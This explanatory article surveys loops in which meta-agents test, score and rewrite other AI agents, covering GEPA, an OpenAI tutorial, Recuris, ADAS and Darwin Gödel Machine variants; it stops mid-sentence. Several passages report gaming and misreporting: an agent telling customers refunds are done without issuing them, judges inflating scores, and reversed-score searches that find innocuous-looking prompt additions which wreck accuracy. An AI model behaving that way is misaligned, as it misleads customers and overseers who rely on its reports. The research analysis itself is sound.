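# AI agents that test, score and rewrite other AI agents

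## What is a loop in which AI agents improve other agents?

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools and take several steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix software bugs and search the web, but the agents fail often enough that they need continual improvement. At first, people did this by reading through failed runs, editing the agent's instructions and trying again. Researchers have since built systems in which other agents do this work. One or more agents write test cases, run another agent on them, score the results, look for the causes of failures and rewrite that agent's instructions, tools or code. They then repeat the process with the new version.

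*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes an agent as a language model working in a cycle, unlike a model that answers one question and stops. The agent receives information about its surroundings, chooses an action, gets the result back and continues until it meets a stopping condition. The *harness*, which some authors call the scaffold, is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: prompts (written instructions), tools, memory, checks and control code. Because a harness consists of text and ordinary code, a person or another agent can edit it.

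The agents in such a loop have two roles. The *task agent* does the work and is the agent the loop is meant to improve. The *meta-agent* proposes changes to the task agent. Both can run on the same model with different harnesses. Some builders split the meta-agent's job. For example, the system in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has a proposer that suggests edits to a harness and a selector that picks among them.

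### One turn of the loop

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. Its harness contains a page of instructions with the refund policy, and tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund and handing the customer over to a human. The shop uses a meta-agent to reduce the agent's mistakes.

The meta-agent starts by writing test cases, say 50 of them. Each has a customer's message, the state of the order records and the outcome the policy requires. In one, a customer has returned a jacket within the deadline and should get her money back. In another, a customer has sent back one of three items and wants a refund for the whole order, which the policy forbids.

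The task agent then runs on all 50, and the program saves a *trace* of each run, which is a record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. An *evaluator* then scores each run. It can be a program test that inspects the order records afterwards, a comparison with a reference answer, or a *judge*, which is a language model that reads the run and grades it. The choice of evaluator matters for refunds because an agent can write that the money is on its way without calling the refund tool. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a real loop of this kind for the customer-service agent of a food-delivery business in seven regions. Its simulated tests check the business records after each run to see whether a refund or cancellation took place, whatever the agent told the customer.

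The shop's agent passes 30 of its 50 cases. The meta-agent reads the traces of the 20 failures and looks for a cause that several of them share. It might find that the agent refunds whole orders when the customer returned only part of one. The prompt could be at fault, but the lookup tool could also be returning incomplete orders, or the meta-agent could have written a case with the wrong expected outcome. Jiang and colleagues use a separate step to sort model errors from defects in the instructions, tools or harness before changing anything.

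In the shop's case, the meta-agent traces the failures to the prompt and adds a paragraph about partial returns. The agent runs again with the rewritten prompt and passes 33 of 50.

The last part is the *acceptance rule*, which decides whether a proposed change replaces the current version. The obvious rule is to keep the version with the higher total, which here is the new prompt. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Designer-RSI, that accepts a change only if at least one replayed case improves and no other case gets worse. Under that rule, the shop would reject the new prompt if it failed any of the 30 cases that the old prompt passed, even with its higher total of 33. At the other extreme, a method named ACE keeps its edits without any separate performance test.

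Zhou and colleagues also write one turn of the loop as a formula. Let *A* be the current system, *P* the step that proposes a candidate, *F* the step that attaches feedback to it and *R* the step that decides what to keep. If we leave out each step's settings, the next version is *R*(*A*, *F*(*P*(*A*))). The output of one turn is the input of the next, so later edits build on whatever *R* keeps, good or bad.

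### Is 33 better than 30?

The example doesn't settle this. The three extra passes could be luck, because a language model's output can vary from run to run. If both prompts were tested again, the old one might pass 33 cases and the new one 29.

The passes could also be real but mean little, because the meta-agent wrote its new paragraph after reading these particular failures, and the paragraph may suit these customers and few others. Researchers therefore divide cases into a *search set*, whose results guide the rewriting (here, the 50 cases), and a *held-out set*, which the builders keep away from the loop and use only to measure the result. If the refund agent also does better on 200 requests that weren't used in the rewriting, the shop has a much better reason to trust the new prompt.

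Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, count tasks as held out only if nobody has used them to select changes, versions or settings. Suppose the shop produces ten prompts, tries all ten on its 200 reserved requests and ships the winner. Because the reserved requests were used to choose the winner, its score on them overstates how good it is. In their census of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 60% reported a test on tasks unused for any selection. They used a language model to classify much of the data, and the share fell to 45% in a random sample that a human classified independently and a third reader checked.

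A worse possibility than luck or a narrow fix is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing the intended task better. Suppose the shop's evaluator is a judge that sees only the agent's messages. A prompt could then gain several passes by making the agent assure every eligible customer, warmly and in detail, that the refund has gone through, even though the agent has issued no refunds. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the loop keeps whatever scores well.

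Fresh cases do not help if the same judge grades them. The census cites a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while a hidden check against exact answers showed no change in accuracy. A convincing test of the refund agent therefore needs new customers and a grader that does not miss the same errors as the one inside the loop. If the shop installs the new prompt and it is no better across the range of requests that customers really send, the shop has made a *false acceptance*, which some papers call a false promotion or a false commit.

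### What the meta-agent can rewrite

In the example, the meta-agent changed a paragraph of a prompt. Many systems make changes of about this size to a prompt or a skill file, a reusable package of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. GEPA, a method that Zhou and colleagues summarise, uses traces and feedback to propose new instructions, then evaluates the candidates before keeping any.

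A meta-agent with wider permissions can rewrite the whole harness. For the refund agent, it could write a new tool that calculates partial refunds, add a check that blocks any payment above the order's value, or change the sequence of the agent's steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits a coding agent's program in this way, tests the result and keeps an archive of versions to build on.

The loop can also change the meta-agent. In Hyperagents, the system can modify both the task agent and the meta-agent, so a successful edit might alter how the system reads traces or chooses what to try next.

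Only this last kind of change, a change to the meta-agent itself, makes the loop recursive. If a fixed meta-agent proposes edits to the refund agent for 100 turns, the refund agent's prompt may end up far better, but the procedure that proposes the hundredth edit is the same one that proposed the first. If the meta-agent changes at turn 10, the altered version makes the proposals from turn 11 on, including proposals about itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives a test for recursion, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

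In some systems, one agent is both the task agent and the meta-agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agent edits its own code, so each edit to the task agent also changes the meta-agent, and the loop passes the test. Memory is a harder case. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, the loop records each edit it selects, the recurring problem behind it, a prediction made before the run of which tasks the edit would fix, and the actual result. The proposer and the selector read the entire record in every round, so their later decisions draw on more experience than their first ones, even if their instructions never change. If memory counts as part of a harness, the meta-agent has changed a little.

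Researchers disagree about which systems to call recursive. Zhou and colleagues use the term for any system that modifies itself, keeps the changes and uses the updated version for later tasks and later modifications. This definition covers much of the work on skills and memory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics, uses "self-evolution" only for changes that a system generates from experience and keeps, and "recursive" only when the improver itself is revised. The narrower usage is more helpful because the broader one hides a large difference in what researchers claim. In the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, researchers called their own work recursive in 90 studies but claimed a better improvement procedure in only 26 of them.

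A recursive loop is not necessarily better than one with a fixed meta-agent. Being allowed to edit the meta-agent does not make the edits good, and a loop that leaves it fixed can still keep producing better refund agents, which would satisfy most businesses.

In all three cases, the model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness. The loops described so far change Σ and hold θ constant. Changes to the harness are typically faster and easier to undo than retraining. For example, a shop can restore yesterday's prompt in seconds. The drawback is that the harness can only work with what the fixed model can already do.

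CARE is an exception. Jiang and colleagues retrain a mid-sized model on its failures, which an outside model first inspects and corrects. Over five rounds, the share of inspected conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the commercial model it was meant to replace. The developers took these measurements themselves, and accuracy on simulated cases rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%.

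### From Good's argument to the loops of 2026

The idea is much older than language models. Its best-known version comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such activities could design even better machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this describes a feedback process in technological development and does not require one program that rewrites its own code. A group of agents, evaluators and people can form the loop together. Later researchers tried to build or specify parts of it. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO treated its own rules of thumb as code that it could modify and test. Jürgen Schmidhuber criticized it for relying heavily on its user to judge the output and remove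 bad rules, a criticism repeated in a survey he co-authored with Ren and colleagues. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 would change its code only after proving that the change would be beneficial. Builders of language-model agents have dropped the requirement for proof and instead run the changed agent and check its score.

In early versions, from 2022 and 2023, researchers had language models write many candidate prompts and kept those that scored best on example tasks. In Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, a model criticises an attempt in words and uses the criticism in the next one. Systems that rewrite harness code followed between 2024 and 2026. They include STOP, which edits the program around a fixed model, and then the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. In 2026 the subject had its own workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop's organisers wrote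 of agents that "now rewrite their own codebases or prompts".

Most of the literature is very recent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants up to 17 October 2026 and found 173 records, of which 153 dated from 2026, 106 of them from September onwards. Part of that surge must reflect the label's growing popularity, since the search only finds papers that use it. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu searched more broadly and still found that 74% of its 1,250 papers came from 2026, though one of its two rounds of collection favoured recent work. Nearly all of those papers study systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator, with an automatic score guiding the changes while people audit the outcome and control deployment. The *AI4AI Survey* (2026) similarly finds that AI systems increasingly excel at planning,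 coding, experimentation and repair, while people still largely decide the goals and what counts as progress.

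## How do agents diagnose failures and rewrite another agent's prompt?

A failed test case rarely shows why the agent went wrong. In the refund example, the meta-agent had to read the traces to find the cause. Loops that rewrite prompts differ mainly in what evidence the meta-agent gets for this diagnosis and in how the program chooses among the meta-agent's prompts.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEPA* that a model can learn more from a written account of a failure than from a numerical score. Their method, also called GEPA, follows earlier work, including the prompt-search methods APE and OPRO, as well as DSPy, a framework for tuning the prompts in a chain of model calls.

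### One turn of GEPA

GEPA starts from a system with one or more prompts. It uses a set of training cases to find failures and a set of validation cases to compare prompts. Both sets guide the rewriting, so both belong to the search set, and the researchers measure the final result on separate test cases. A turn goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks an earlier version of the system as the parent, and one of its prompts to revise.
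2. It runs the parent on three training cases and saves the traces.
3. A feedback function, which the developers write for each task, gives every run a score and a comment.
4. A language model reads the current prompt, the runs and the comments, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same three cases and discards it if the score does not improve.
6. If the score does improve, GEPA runs the new version on all the validation cases and adds it to the pool of possible parents.

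GEPA continues until it has used up its budget of runs, then returns the version with the best average score on the validation cases.

Much of the diagnosis comes from the comments in step 3. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the comment lists the relevant articles the system has not yet found. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions such as using a word at least three times, the comment lists which instructions the answer followed and which it broke. Someone has to write a function to produce these comments, which is easy when the correct articles are already recorded but much harder when nobody knows why a run failed.

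In one HotpotQA system, the original prompt was a one-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of what the first search had found. GEPA expanded it into a long set of instructions, including one to look for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. In the prompt's example, the summary gives the population of one parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The general advice could help with any question of this type, but the Madeira example, which probably came from a training case, will help with far fewer.

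### Choosing the next parent

The obvious parent is the prompt with the best average so far. GEPA instead looks at which prompt does best on each case. Suppose the refund shop has three prompts and three validation cases, and a pass scores 1:

| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Prompts B and C have the same total, but GEPA keeps B because no other prompt solves case 2. It drops C because A does at least as well on every case and better on case 3. GEPA then picks A or B at random as the parent to revise, weighted by the number of cases each one leads. A leads two and B leads one, so A has a two-thirds chance of being picked. If GEPA always revised the prompt with the highest total, it would keep working on A and might never use whatever B does right on case 2.

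This is called Pareto selection, after the idea in economics of an option that no other option beats on every count. Agrawal and colleagues tested it by changing only how GEPA chose which prompt to revise. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the starting prompts scored 48.8 on average. Always revising the best prompt raised the average to 54.9, keeping a pool of the four best raised it to 54.0, and Pareto selection raised it to 61.3. About half of GEPA's gain in this test depended on which prompts it chose to revise. The method is weaker when results vary from run to run, because a prompt that passes one hard case by luck looks exactly like B.

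### What GEPA gained, and at what cost

The main comparison covers six benchmarks in mathematics, search, instruction-following and privacy. The methods compared with GEPA include GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, and MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimizer that writes instructions and adds worked examples to the prompt. The researchers capped GEPA's budget at roughly what MIPROv2 had used on each benchmark.

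| Method | Runs per benchmark with Qwen3 8B | Average score, Qwen3 8B | Average score, GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | none | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 24,000 | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | close to GEPA's | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | 1,839 to 7,051 | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used most of its runs for validation. Of the runs it needed to reach its best prompt, between 79 and 737 were training runs that supplied feedback. The GEPA runs with GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, cost $86 in total.

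The results behind the averages are uneven. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised HotpotQA from 42.3 to 62.3 but IFBench only from 36.9 to 38.6, or about five more successes in 294 test cases. GRPO beat GEPA by 38.0 to 32.0 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, but that test has only 30 problems, each run five times, so the difference is nine answers out of 150. A variant that merges prompts from two branches of the search did slightly better than plain GEPA with GPT-4.1 Mini but worse with Qwen3 8B, where it scored 28.2 on IFBench, well below the original prompt's 36.9.

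With both models, GEPA gained least on IFBench, whose test cases contain kinds of instruction that the researchers deliberately kept out of the search set. This is consistent with a later test in which GEPA transferred weakly to new tasks. Transfer between models was better. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts it developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

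GEPA can also make an agent worse if its score rewards worse performance. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and had GEPA look for harmless-looking additions to a mathematics prompt. The additions it found included remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and they cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. Most of the answers ended with the prompt's final-answer placeholder instead of a number.

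### A working loop from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial written with the consulting firm Bain, provides code for a simpler loop. The task agent summarizes sections of a document for a drug application, starting from a prompt that says little more than "produce a summary". Four graders then score each summary from 0 to 1:

| Grader | What it checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | The share of the section's chemical names, from a fixed list, that the summary repeats exactly | 0.80 |
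| Length | How close the summary is to 100 words, with full marks from 80 to 120 | 0.85 |
| Similarity | How close the summary is to the section when software converts both texts to vectors | 0.85 |
| Judge | Whether the important technical facts survive, according to GPT-4.1 | 0.85 |

A summary passes if at least three of the four graders pass it, or if its average score is at least 0.85. Otherwise, the loop calls a meta-agent, which receives the current prompt, the section, the summary and the reasons for failure, and writes a new prompt. The judge gives reasons specific to the summary, but the other graders give stock sentences. When the summary omits chemical names, for example, the reason given is only that some are missing, so the meta-agent has to compare the summary with the section to find out which.

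The task agent then retries the section with the new prompt. Once the section passes or has been tried three times, the loop moves on to the next one with the latest prompt. It stops after the last section, which is the fifth in the sample run.

Unlike GEPA, this loop never checks whether a new prompt beats the old one. On the first section of the sample run, the original prompt averaged 0.805 and failed. The second rewrite averaged only 0.762 but passed, because three graders now scored it above their pass marks. The fifth rewrite passed the last three sections with an average of 0.802, but the original prompt never ran on those sections, so this run doesn't show whether the five rewrites improved the agent.

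The final prompt is also strange for a summarizer, because it forbids the agent to "paraphrase, summarize, interpret, synthesize" the source. Two of the graders reward closeness to the original text, and the meta-agent's fixed instructions are to write prompts that preserve all explicit information, which probably explains the drift towards copying. OpenAI warns that the method can overfit to the graders' immediate feedback, and recommends that a human approve new prompts in real use.

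The tutorial's explanation is that the loop restores the prompt with the highest cumulative score, but its code restores the most recent prompt to pass a section. Both rules choose the fifth rewrite in the sample run, so the difference has no effect there. Neither rule is good, because the code can pass over an earlier prompt that scored higher, and a cumulative score favours prompts that have run on more sections. For example, a prompt with a perfect 4 on its only section would lose to the fifth rewrite, which totalled 9.63 over three.

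OpenAI also runs GEPA on the same task and says GEPA produces a more general prompt, partly because it trains on one dataset and validates on another. In the published code, however, the validation set is a copy of the first tenth of the training set, so GEPA could learn from the same sections it was validated on. The best validation score rose slightly, from 0.218 to 0.235.

### Finding the part at fault

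OpenAI's loop treats every failure as a fault in the prompt because the prompt is the only thing the meta-agent can change. An agent with a memory, a set of skills and automatic checks can fail in more ways, and a better prompt will not help if a check rejects correct work. Such faults are difficult to locate from ordinary logs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), automated methods identified which agent in a group caused a failure in 53.5% of cases, and which step caused it in only 14.2%.

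Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, tackle this with a system named Recuris. It divides the agent's memory into four components, each of which can fail in its own way:

- The skill library holds written procedures, such as how to exchange an item. A procedure can be missing or wrong.
- The working-memory specification defines how the agent keeps its list of goals and their status. It can leave out a goal or record its status wrongly.
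- The invocation policy decides when to show the agent a skill, and which one. It can choose badly, act late or do nothing.
- The checkers decide from the results of tool calls whether a goal is complete. They can accept unfinished work or reject finished work.

One of their benchmarks, τ²-Retail, resembles the refund shop. In one case, a simulated customer wanted to return three items and exchange an e-reader. An ordinary agent told the customer that everything was confirmed without calling the return or exchange tool. Under Recuris, each goal stays open until a tool returns a matching receipt.

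Recuris also saves a more detailed trace than a plain transcript. At each step it records the list of goals, the skills the agent received, the action, the result and the checkers' decisions. The meta-agent uses this record to assign each failure to one component, then edits only the components it has identified. Yu and colleagues describe the assignment as a decision about where a repair is most likely to help, because a failure may have several causes. The meta-agent can also decline to patch anything. In one round it attributed a group of failures to the surrounding harness, which it had no permission to edit, and proposed no fix.

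To test the diagnosis, Yu and colleagues deliberately broke one component at a time and asked a judge to name it. They left out one of the four components, the checkers, because removing them had no effect on this benchmark. With three components left, a judge that always gave the same answer would be right a third of the time. The judge was right in 13.0% of cases when it saw only the outcome, 37.0% with the ordinary transcript and 64.8% with the detailed trace. The largest difference was for faults in the invocation policy. The judge never found these from an ordinary transcript, which doesn't show that a skill failed to appear, but it found 38.9% of them with the detailed trace. The test was small, with 27 broken memories judged twice under each condition. Each memory had a single known fault, which made the faults easier to diagnose than real failures.

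### How well the repairs worked

Recuris accepts a patch only if it repairs the failures that prompted it and causes no more than a preset amount of damage on a separate set of development tasks, some of which the current memory already solves. On τ²-Retail, the meta-agent learned from 16 tasks, the acceptance rule used 12 more, and the remaining 86 were held out.

Twelve development tasks were too few to judge patches reliably. In one round, a patch raised the repair rate on its source tasks from 21% to 57% and improved the development score by 6.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8.3 to +22.9 and the acceptance rule rejected it. The same patch later scored 11.9 points above the starting memory on the held-out tasks. In a separate run that recorded development scores but did not use them to accept or reject patches, all three resulting versions beat the starting memory by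 at least 14.5 points. Enforcing the rule did not prevent setbacks either. In the run that enforced it, held-out success rose from 54.1% to 71.5% over two accepted versions, but the final version scored only 63.4%.

Yu and colleagues then gave the finished memory to other models without further changes. On τ²-Retail, Claude Opus 5 rose from 72.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.3% to 76.1%, although these figures cover all 114 tasks, including the 28 that the loop had used. Across four benchmarks and ten models, Recuris improved the score in 35 of 37 comparisons. In 12 of the 37, the confidence interval for the gain excluded zero.

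It is less clear that locating faults produced these gains. Over eight accepted patches, the meta-agent wrote almost entirely to the skill library, adding 51 skills and revising two. Yet when the researchers removed the skills from a finished memory and kept the goal-tracking, the agent still completed 82.0% of τ²-Retail tasks, compared with 83.6% for the full system and 58.1% for the agent alone. With skills but no goal-tracking, it completed only 60.1%. None of the reported comparisons directly tests the value of locating faults by comparing Recuris with a loop that rewrites the whole memory after each failure. The experiment with broken components is therefore better evidence for the diagnosis than the benchmark scores are.

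The detailed trace did help to uncover a broken connection between the agent and one late version of the memory. The agent had not received a single skill from that version on any of the 86 held-out tasks. The version scored little better than the starting memory, and from the score alone, this could have meant that the meta-agent had run out of useful ideas.

Recuris was much less successful on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks that have little in common. In thirteen runs of the loop, no patch passed the acceptance rule. Yu and colleagues then tried a different procedure, in which the agent gets four attempts at each task and the meta-agent rewrites its memory after every failure. This solved 53 of 87 tasks, compared with 30 for a single attempt by the ordinary agent. But four attempts with an unchanged memory solved 51, so nearly all of the improvement came from trying again.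 The same explanation could apply to OpenAI's sample run, where every new prompt also gave the task agent another attempt at the section it had just failed.

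## How do agents redesign another agent's code?

A refund agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt to check which items a customer has returned. The harness can enforce this by blocking every payment until the check has run. A meta-agent that can only rewrite the prompt cannot add that block.

Code also determines how the agent searches, what it remembers, which tools it has, what happens after an error and how many agents work on a task. For the refund shop, a meta-agent with access to the code could change it to have three agents vote on every disputed refund, or to save each run's progress so that a crash doesn't wipe out the work.

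*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) argues for searching over agents' code, because a method that changes only prompts can never change an agent's workflow. Python can express any computation, so a search over Python programs could in principle reach any agent design. Finding a good one is harder, because the number of possible programs is unlimited and each test takes many model calls. The systems below differ mainly in how they choose what to try next.

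### Writing new agents from an archive

Hu and colleagues named this research area ADAS, after the title of their paper, and built an algorithm for it called Meta Agent Search. A fixed meta-agent writes a Python function that takes in a task and returns an answer. A framework of fewer than 100 lines supplies basic operations such as calling a model. The search works like this:

1. The program fills an archive with hand-designed agents and their scores.
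2. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code.
3. The meta-agent reviews its draft twice to check that the design is new.
4. The program runs the new agent on validation tasks. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.
5. The program adds the new agent and its score to the archive, however low the score, and returns to step 2.

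ADAS gives the meta-agent an archive of earlier agents and asks for something interestingly new, without picking a parent to revise. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes ADAS and similar loops as including an explicit step that selects which archive entries the meta-agent sees, so that step partly determines which earlier agents a new design builds on.

Keeping low-scoring agents helped the search on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. The best agent it found there had an elaborate feedback step that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. None of these ideas had scored especially well when first tried.

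Hu and colleagues also compared their search with OPRO, an early prompt optimizer, on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Mixed subjects | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The advantage of code over prompts is large in the first two rows and within the margin of error in the last two. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model lacked knowledge that the harder questions required and no harness could supply. The scores are dated, since GPT-4 wrote the agents and GPT-3.5 ran them. The table also doesn't show how code search would compare with a recent prompt optimizer such as GEPA, because it uses the older OPRO.

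### Coding agents that edit themselves

The meta-agent in ADAS never changes. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) removes the division between meta-agent and task agent. Its coding agent can edit its whole codebase, including its prompts and tools. In each round, the program tests the newest version on a set of benchmarks. It then prompts the best version so far to look through the records of all earlier versions, find one improvement and implement it.

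"Best" here means the highest utility, which combines accuracy, cost and time:

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Cost and time count only up to those limits, and the program halves the utility of any run that times out. An agent that solves a problem in 120 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.85. An agent that gives up immediately at no cost gets 0.5, about the same as one that solves the problem for $10 just before the deadline. A developer who cared mainly about correct answers would want to give correctness more weight.

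Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's accuracy rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Version 12 scored 44%, version 13 only 27%, and version 14 53%, the highest score. The loop always went back to the best version so far, so it did not have to build on version 13. At first, the agent could change a file only by overwriting it. Its additions included tools for editing part of a file and for finding where a program defines a symbol. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying reasoning model was already strong, the agent found little to improve.

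*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) also had a coding agent edit itself, but let it branch from many earlier versions. The program picks each parent at random from an archive of these versions. Any version can be picked, with a probability roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of children it already has. For example, a version that scores 30% and has one child is about three times as likely to be picked as one that scores 40% and has four.

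The chosen parent then reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The program keeps the child if the child runs and can still edit a codebase. This rule is much looser than the usual acceptance rule because the child does not have to score higher than its parent. The agent cannot edit this rule or the rule for choosing parents.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple agent to leave room for improvement. It had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agents ran on 2024 and early 2025 models. In a 2026 experiment on a similar sample of SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent used a small open model and scored 68.3% before any self-editing.

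### Giving the meta-agent the whole record

The meta-agent in ADAS saw the archived agents' code and scores, but not the logs of their runs. Hu and colleagues listed adding those logs as a possible improvement. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) stores the source code, scores and full logs of every candidate harness as files. Its meta-agent is a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, which searches these files with ordinary command-line tools.

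One test of a harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of records (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than a model can read at once. Earlier methods passed on at most about 30,000 tokens of scores, summaries or selected examples. In Lee and colleagues' most demanding experiment, the meta-agent instead opened a median of 82 files per round and looked at more than 20 earlier candidates.

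In each round, the meta-agent reads whatever it wants and writes a few new harnesses. The program checks that they follow the required interface, tests the valid ones on the search set and saves the results. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The meta-agent can revise any earlier version, though it often started from a strong one. At the end, the program returns every harness that no other harness beats on all the chosen measures. If those measures are accuracy and the amount of text sent to the model, it might return a harness that is slightly less accurate than another but sends much less text. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) and *HERO* (2026) both report experiments with a version that selects only the harness with the best search score, and *HERO* kept the initial harness if no candidate beat it.

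Lee and colleagues tested whether the traces were worth their bulk. On a text-classification task, they varied what the meta-agent could read:

| What the meta-agent could read | Median accuracy of its harnesses | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and code | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Scores, code and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Scores, code and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The summaries barely helped, perhaps because whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter. A harness might discard an example early in a run and give a wrong answer much later, and a summary of the wrong answer may not mention the discarded example.

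On held-out classification tests, the chosen harness averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed competitor. It also added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input as ACE did. Most of the difference in scores came from one dataset, which tests predicting criminal charges from case descriptions. The harness scored 45% on that dataset and ACE scored 29%. On a chemistry dataset, the harness did slightly worse than ACE.

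Unlike the two self-editing systems, Meta-Harness never changes its meta-agent. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) points out that Meta-Harness uses an outside frontier model to write the harness for another model. It could therefore improve when someone releases a better coding agent, but its own loop doesn't produce one.

### Keep the best version or keep them all?

All four systems save their earlier versions. They differ in which of these versions can shape the next one:

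| System | What the next version builds on | What the loop keeps as a possible starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Ideas from the archive | Every agent it has tested |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The version with the highest utility | Only the best version so far |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A random parent, weighted by score and number of children | Every version that can still edit code |
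| Meta-Harness | Whatever the meta-agent chooses | Every harness it has tested |

Keeping only the best version saves money because the loop doesn't develop agents that look worse. This works well when each improvement helps by itself, but the loop discards any useful change that lowers the score until another change completes it. For instance, a new search tool might slow the refund agent down until a later version learns when to call it. The loop may also build for many rounds on an average version that got lucky in one test, whereas a loop that keeps an archive continues to develop the others.

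The evidence for archives is limited. Zhang and colleagues found that the Darwin Gödel Machine beat a version without an archive, but that version always built on its most recent self, even if its last edit had made it worse. The experiment shows that continuing from the latest version is risky, but it didn't compare an archive with going back to the best version, the method Robeyns and colleagues used. GEPA's test of parent selection is more relevant because Pareto selection beat always revising the best version, but it involved prompts rather than code.

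Choosing which version in an archive to edit is also difficult, because a version's own score may be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Ren and colleagues describe as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, scores a version by the results of its whole family. Suppose version A passed 6 of its 10 tests but its descendants passed only 4 of 20, while version B passed 5 of 10 and its descendants passed 18 of 20. A has the higher score of its own, but its family passed only 10 of 30 tests, compared with 23 of 30 for B's. For each version, the program draws a random number from a distribution centred near the family's pass rate, then edits the version with the highest number. The distribution is wider for families with few tests, so a new version can still be chosen.

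### Comparing traces across branches

These refinements improved the choice of parent, but each edit still usually started from one failed run. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents and changed the evidence that the agent reads before an edit. Their system uses three kinds of edit:

- In a *clonal mutation*, the agent reads one of its failed runs, as in the earlier systems.
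- In a *reaction-norm mutation*, it reads its runs on two different tasks, at least one of them a failure, and looks for a weakness that may affect both.
- In a *cross-lineage hybridization*, it reads its own failure alongside another branch's run on the same task.

Suppose one version of the refund agent fails a partial-return case and a version from another branch passes it. The successful trace might show that the other version looked up the warehouse record before replying. The failing version then writes that behaviour into its own code. The program does not copy code between branches, because the two versions may now be organised quite differently. If both versions fail, the program edits the one from the stronger branch and uses the other for contrast. The comparisons require no extra testing because all the traces come from tests the loop has already run.

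Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this could help. In the model, a harness has 100 features, each task depends on five of them, and one of those five is broken. After a single failure, any of the five could be the cause. If two failures have the same cause, it must be a feature that both tasks depend on, and on average there are 1 + 4²/99, or about 1.2, of those. This argument works only if the two failures share a cause and the agent can recognise that they do. Liu and colleagues assume the same in their simulations. When they set the benefit of comparison to zero, the Mendel system did no better than its predecessor.

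They then ran both systems with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on samples of about 60 tasks. The percentages were:

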